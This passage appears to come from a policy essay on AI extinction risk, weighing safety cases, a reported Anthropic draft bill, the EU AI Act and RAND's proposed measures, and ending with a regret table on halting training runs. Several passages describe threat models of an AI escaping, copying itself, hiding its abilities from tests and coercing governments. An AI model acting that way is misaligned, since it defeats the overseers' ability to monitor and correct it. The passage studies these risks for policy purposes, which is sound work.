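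The stated use is also harder to guarantee for an AI than for an oil platform, which stays where its operator put it. A safety case for an AI may assume that the model runs on the company's own computers, under supervision, but the fear about extinction is that the model will escape or that somebody will steal it. Even a perfect case for one developer's model doesn't cover the model a competitor releases a month later.

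The argument itself may also be wrong. If a regulator accepted Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, a safety case with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw could meet it only if the flaw, when present, led to extinction less than once in 100,000 times. No one knows how to show that. A good safety case can therefore support the claim that this model, used in this way for the next six months, is very unlikely to kill everyone, but not the claim that AI in general won't do so.

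### What a court or a regulator would need

Anthropic's own rule lets the company act on a danger it can't rule out, but the law it has proposed would hold the government to a much stricter standard. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington would decide.

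Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of one of these kinds, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

Fifty people is a low threshold, since a single airliner crash can kill several times as many, but showing that the danger is "imminent" would be harder. Suppose evaluators report that they can't tell whether a model could help design a pandemic, which is roughly what the RAND team concluded about pathogens. A judge who followed the bill would have to let the release go ahead. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would give no warning, the government couldn't show that the danger was imminent until it was too late to stop it.

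Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress. Hashim also says the draft arguably makes dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws, but also defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies".

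A government should arguably need stronger evidence than a company does before it restricts an AI product. A company that adds a filter to its own product restricts its customers a little, and they can go elsewhere. A government that blocks a product restricts everybody, and it might use the power against a company it dislikes. On Narayanan and Kapoor's sliding scale, blocking a release needs strong justification and milder measures need less, so a law fits the scale only if it gives the government milder powers to use on weaker evidence.

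The European Union's AI Act divides the burden differently. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. It is up to the developer to argue that its model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. If the European Commission evaluates a model and finds "serious and substantiated concern", which can exist long before any disaster is imminent, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn.

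A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess every such model for loss of control, along with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must state in advance the level of risk they will accept, go ahead only if the model stays within it, and explain their reasoning in a report to the Commission's AI Office. So if evaluators conclude "we can't tell", that would be a problem for the company in Europe, whereas under Anthropic's bill it would make the government lose in an American court.

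The European rules are less strict than they may sound. A company chooses its own acceptable level of risk and doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The code is voluntary, although a company that refuses to sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act moves the burden of proof to developers but doesn't set the standard of proof, which leaves most of the question open for extinction risk.

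### Measures that pay off either way

A government can avoid some of these disputes by choosing measures that would be worthwhile even if AI could never kill everyone. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. People can start a nuclear war or an epidemic without AI. He also argues that research into preventing extinction will reduce lesser harms that are more certain.

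Some of these fit his team's findings better than others. Surveillance fits well, because every week of warning would give isolated communities more time to close themselves off. Controls on gases fit well too, because in the RAND scenario an AI has to evade international monitoring for years. These controls could build on the Kigali Amendment of 2016, under which countries are already cutting their use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent warming gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. The case for fewer warheads is less about preventing extinction, since the team found that even 12,000 probably couldn't kill everyone, and more about reducing the number of deaths in a nuclear war.

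In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national AI strategy rather than as a brake on it. This reasoning might persuade officials who care mostly about beating China.

Governments could also watch for the four capabilities on RAND's list, though some are easier to observe than others. Inspectors could count the chemical plants and power stations where an AI can act without a person's approval. Engineers could measure how long a data centre runs without staff. Laboratories already test how well models persuade people and hide what they are doing. A wish to cause extinction would be the hardest to detect. Laboratories can also test for long-term planning, which Axios mentions but which is not on RAND's list.

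An AI that is good at hiding its actions may also hide this ability, so tests of concealment are least reliable when they matter most. Physical indicators are harder to fake. For example, a technician can see whether a data centre has any staff. But any indicator can lag behind events, as Anthropic found with its own progress. Governments should decide now how they will respond if, say, a data centre runs for six months without people, because they will be tempted to relax the threshold once companies depend on such centres.

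Critics of the study object that most of this list does not address the danger they worry about, an AI taking control. Three of the four measures guard against the pathways RAND chose to examine, and they assume that people will still be in charge of the laboratories, factories and treaties. An AI that had taken control could switch off the surveillance and build any number of warheads. The critics also think watching and waiting is irresponsible if an AI could take control before anyone reacts.

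This is largely right, though the list may do more against loss of control than they allow. Their own example was the bombing of Rotterdam, after which the Netherlands surrendered under threat of further bombing. An AI could use weapons to threaten governments into surrendering, so removing weapons would make that somewhat harder. Safety research addresses loss of control directly. So does *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a separate RAND report that sets out plans for such emergencies and recommends that developers build security into their systems from the start. Still, adopting only Vermeer's list might protect a government well against germs but hardly at all against loss of control.

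### Finding a robust choice

A robust choice turns out reasonably well whichever side is right. To find one, an assessor can list the options, work out how each would fare in each possible state of the world, and look for one that nobody would regret very much.

Suppose there are three possible states. In the first, AI can't cause extinction. In the second, it can do so with weapons such as pathogens while people are still in control. In the third, it can do so only by taking control from them. Suppose also that each danger, if real, has a 1% chance of killing everyone unless people act to prevent it. At the earlier value of $80,000 trillion for everyone now alive, the expected loss from either danger, if real, is $800 trillion.

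RAND's list might cost $1 trillion, halve the danger from weapons and, through safety research, remove 5% of the danger from loss of control. For another $4 trillion, governments could also build and rehearse the means to stop all large training runs within days, without yet using them. Suppose this would halve the danger from loss of control. A long halt starting now would cost $100 trillion on top of RAND's list and remove 70% of the danger from loss of control. The table shows each option's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in trillions of dollars.

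| Option | AI can't cause extinction | Danger from weapons | Danger from loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 800 | 800 | 459 |
| RAND's list | 1 | 401 | 761 | 420 |
| RAND's list and a tested ability to halt | 5 | 405 | 405 | 64 |
| RAND's list and a long halt now | 101 | 501 | 341 | 101 |

An option's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss in the same column. If the danger comes from loss of control, carrying on has a loss of 800 and the halt has a loss of 341, so the regret for carrying on is 459. The ability to halt is not the best option in any column, but its largest regret is 64, lower than the largest regret of any of the other three options.

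The assessor can then work out how sure someone would have to be to choose differently. With these figures, the ability to halt has the lowest expected loss for anyone who gives the last column a probability between about 2% and 60%, whatever they think about weapons. Only someone above 60% should prefer to halt now. A sceptic at 5% and a worried person at 50% could therefore vote for the same budget despite disagreeing about AI.

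All these numbers are invented, so the assessor should vary them and see when the preferred option changes. If the ability to halt were useless in an emergency, because companies ignored the order or the AI had already copied itself elsewhere, its maximum regret would rise from 64 to 424, and the long halt would then have the smallest maximum regret. If a long halt were so widely evaded that it removed only half of the danger from loss of control, it would be worse than the ability to halt in every column. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether governments could stop training runs when they needed to. They could test this with a drill, which would be much easier than determining whether AI will cause human extinction.
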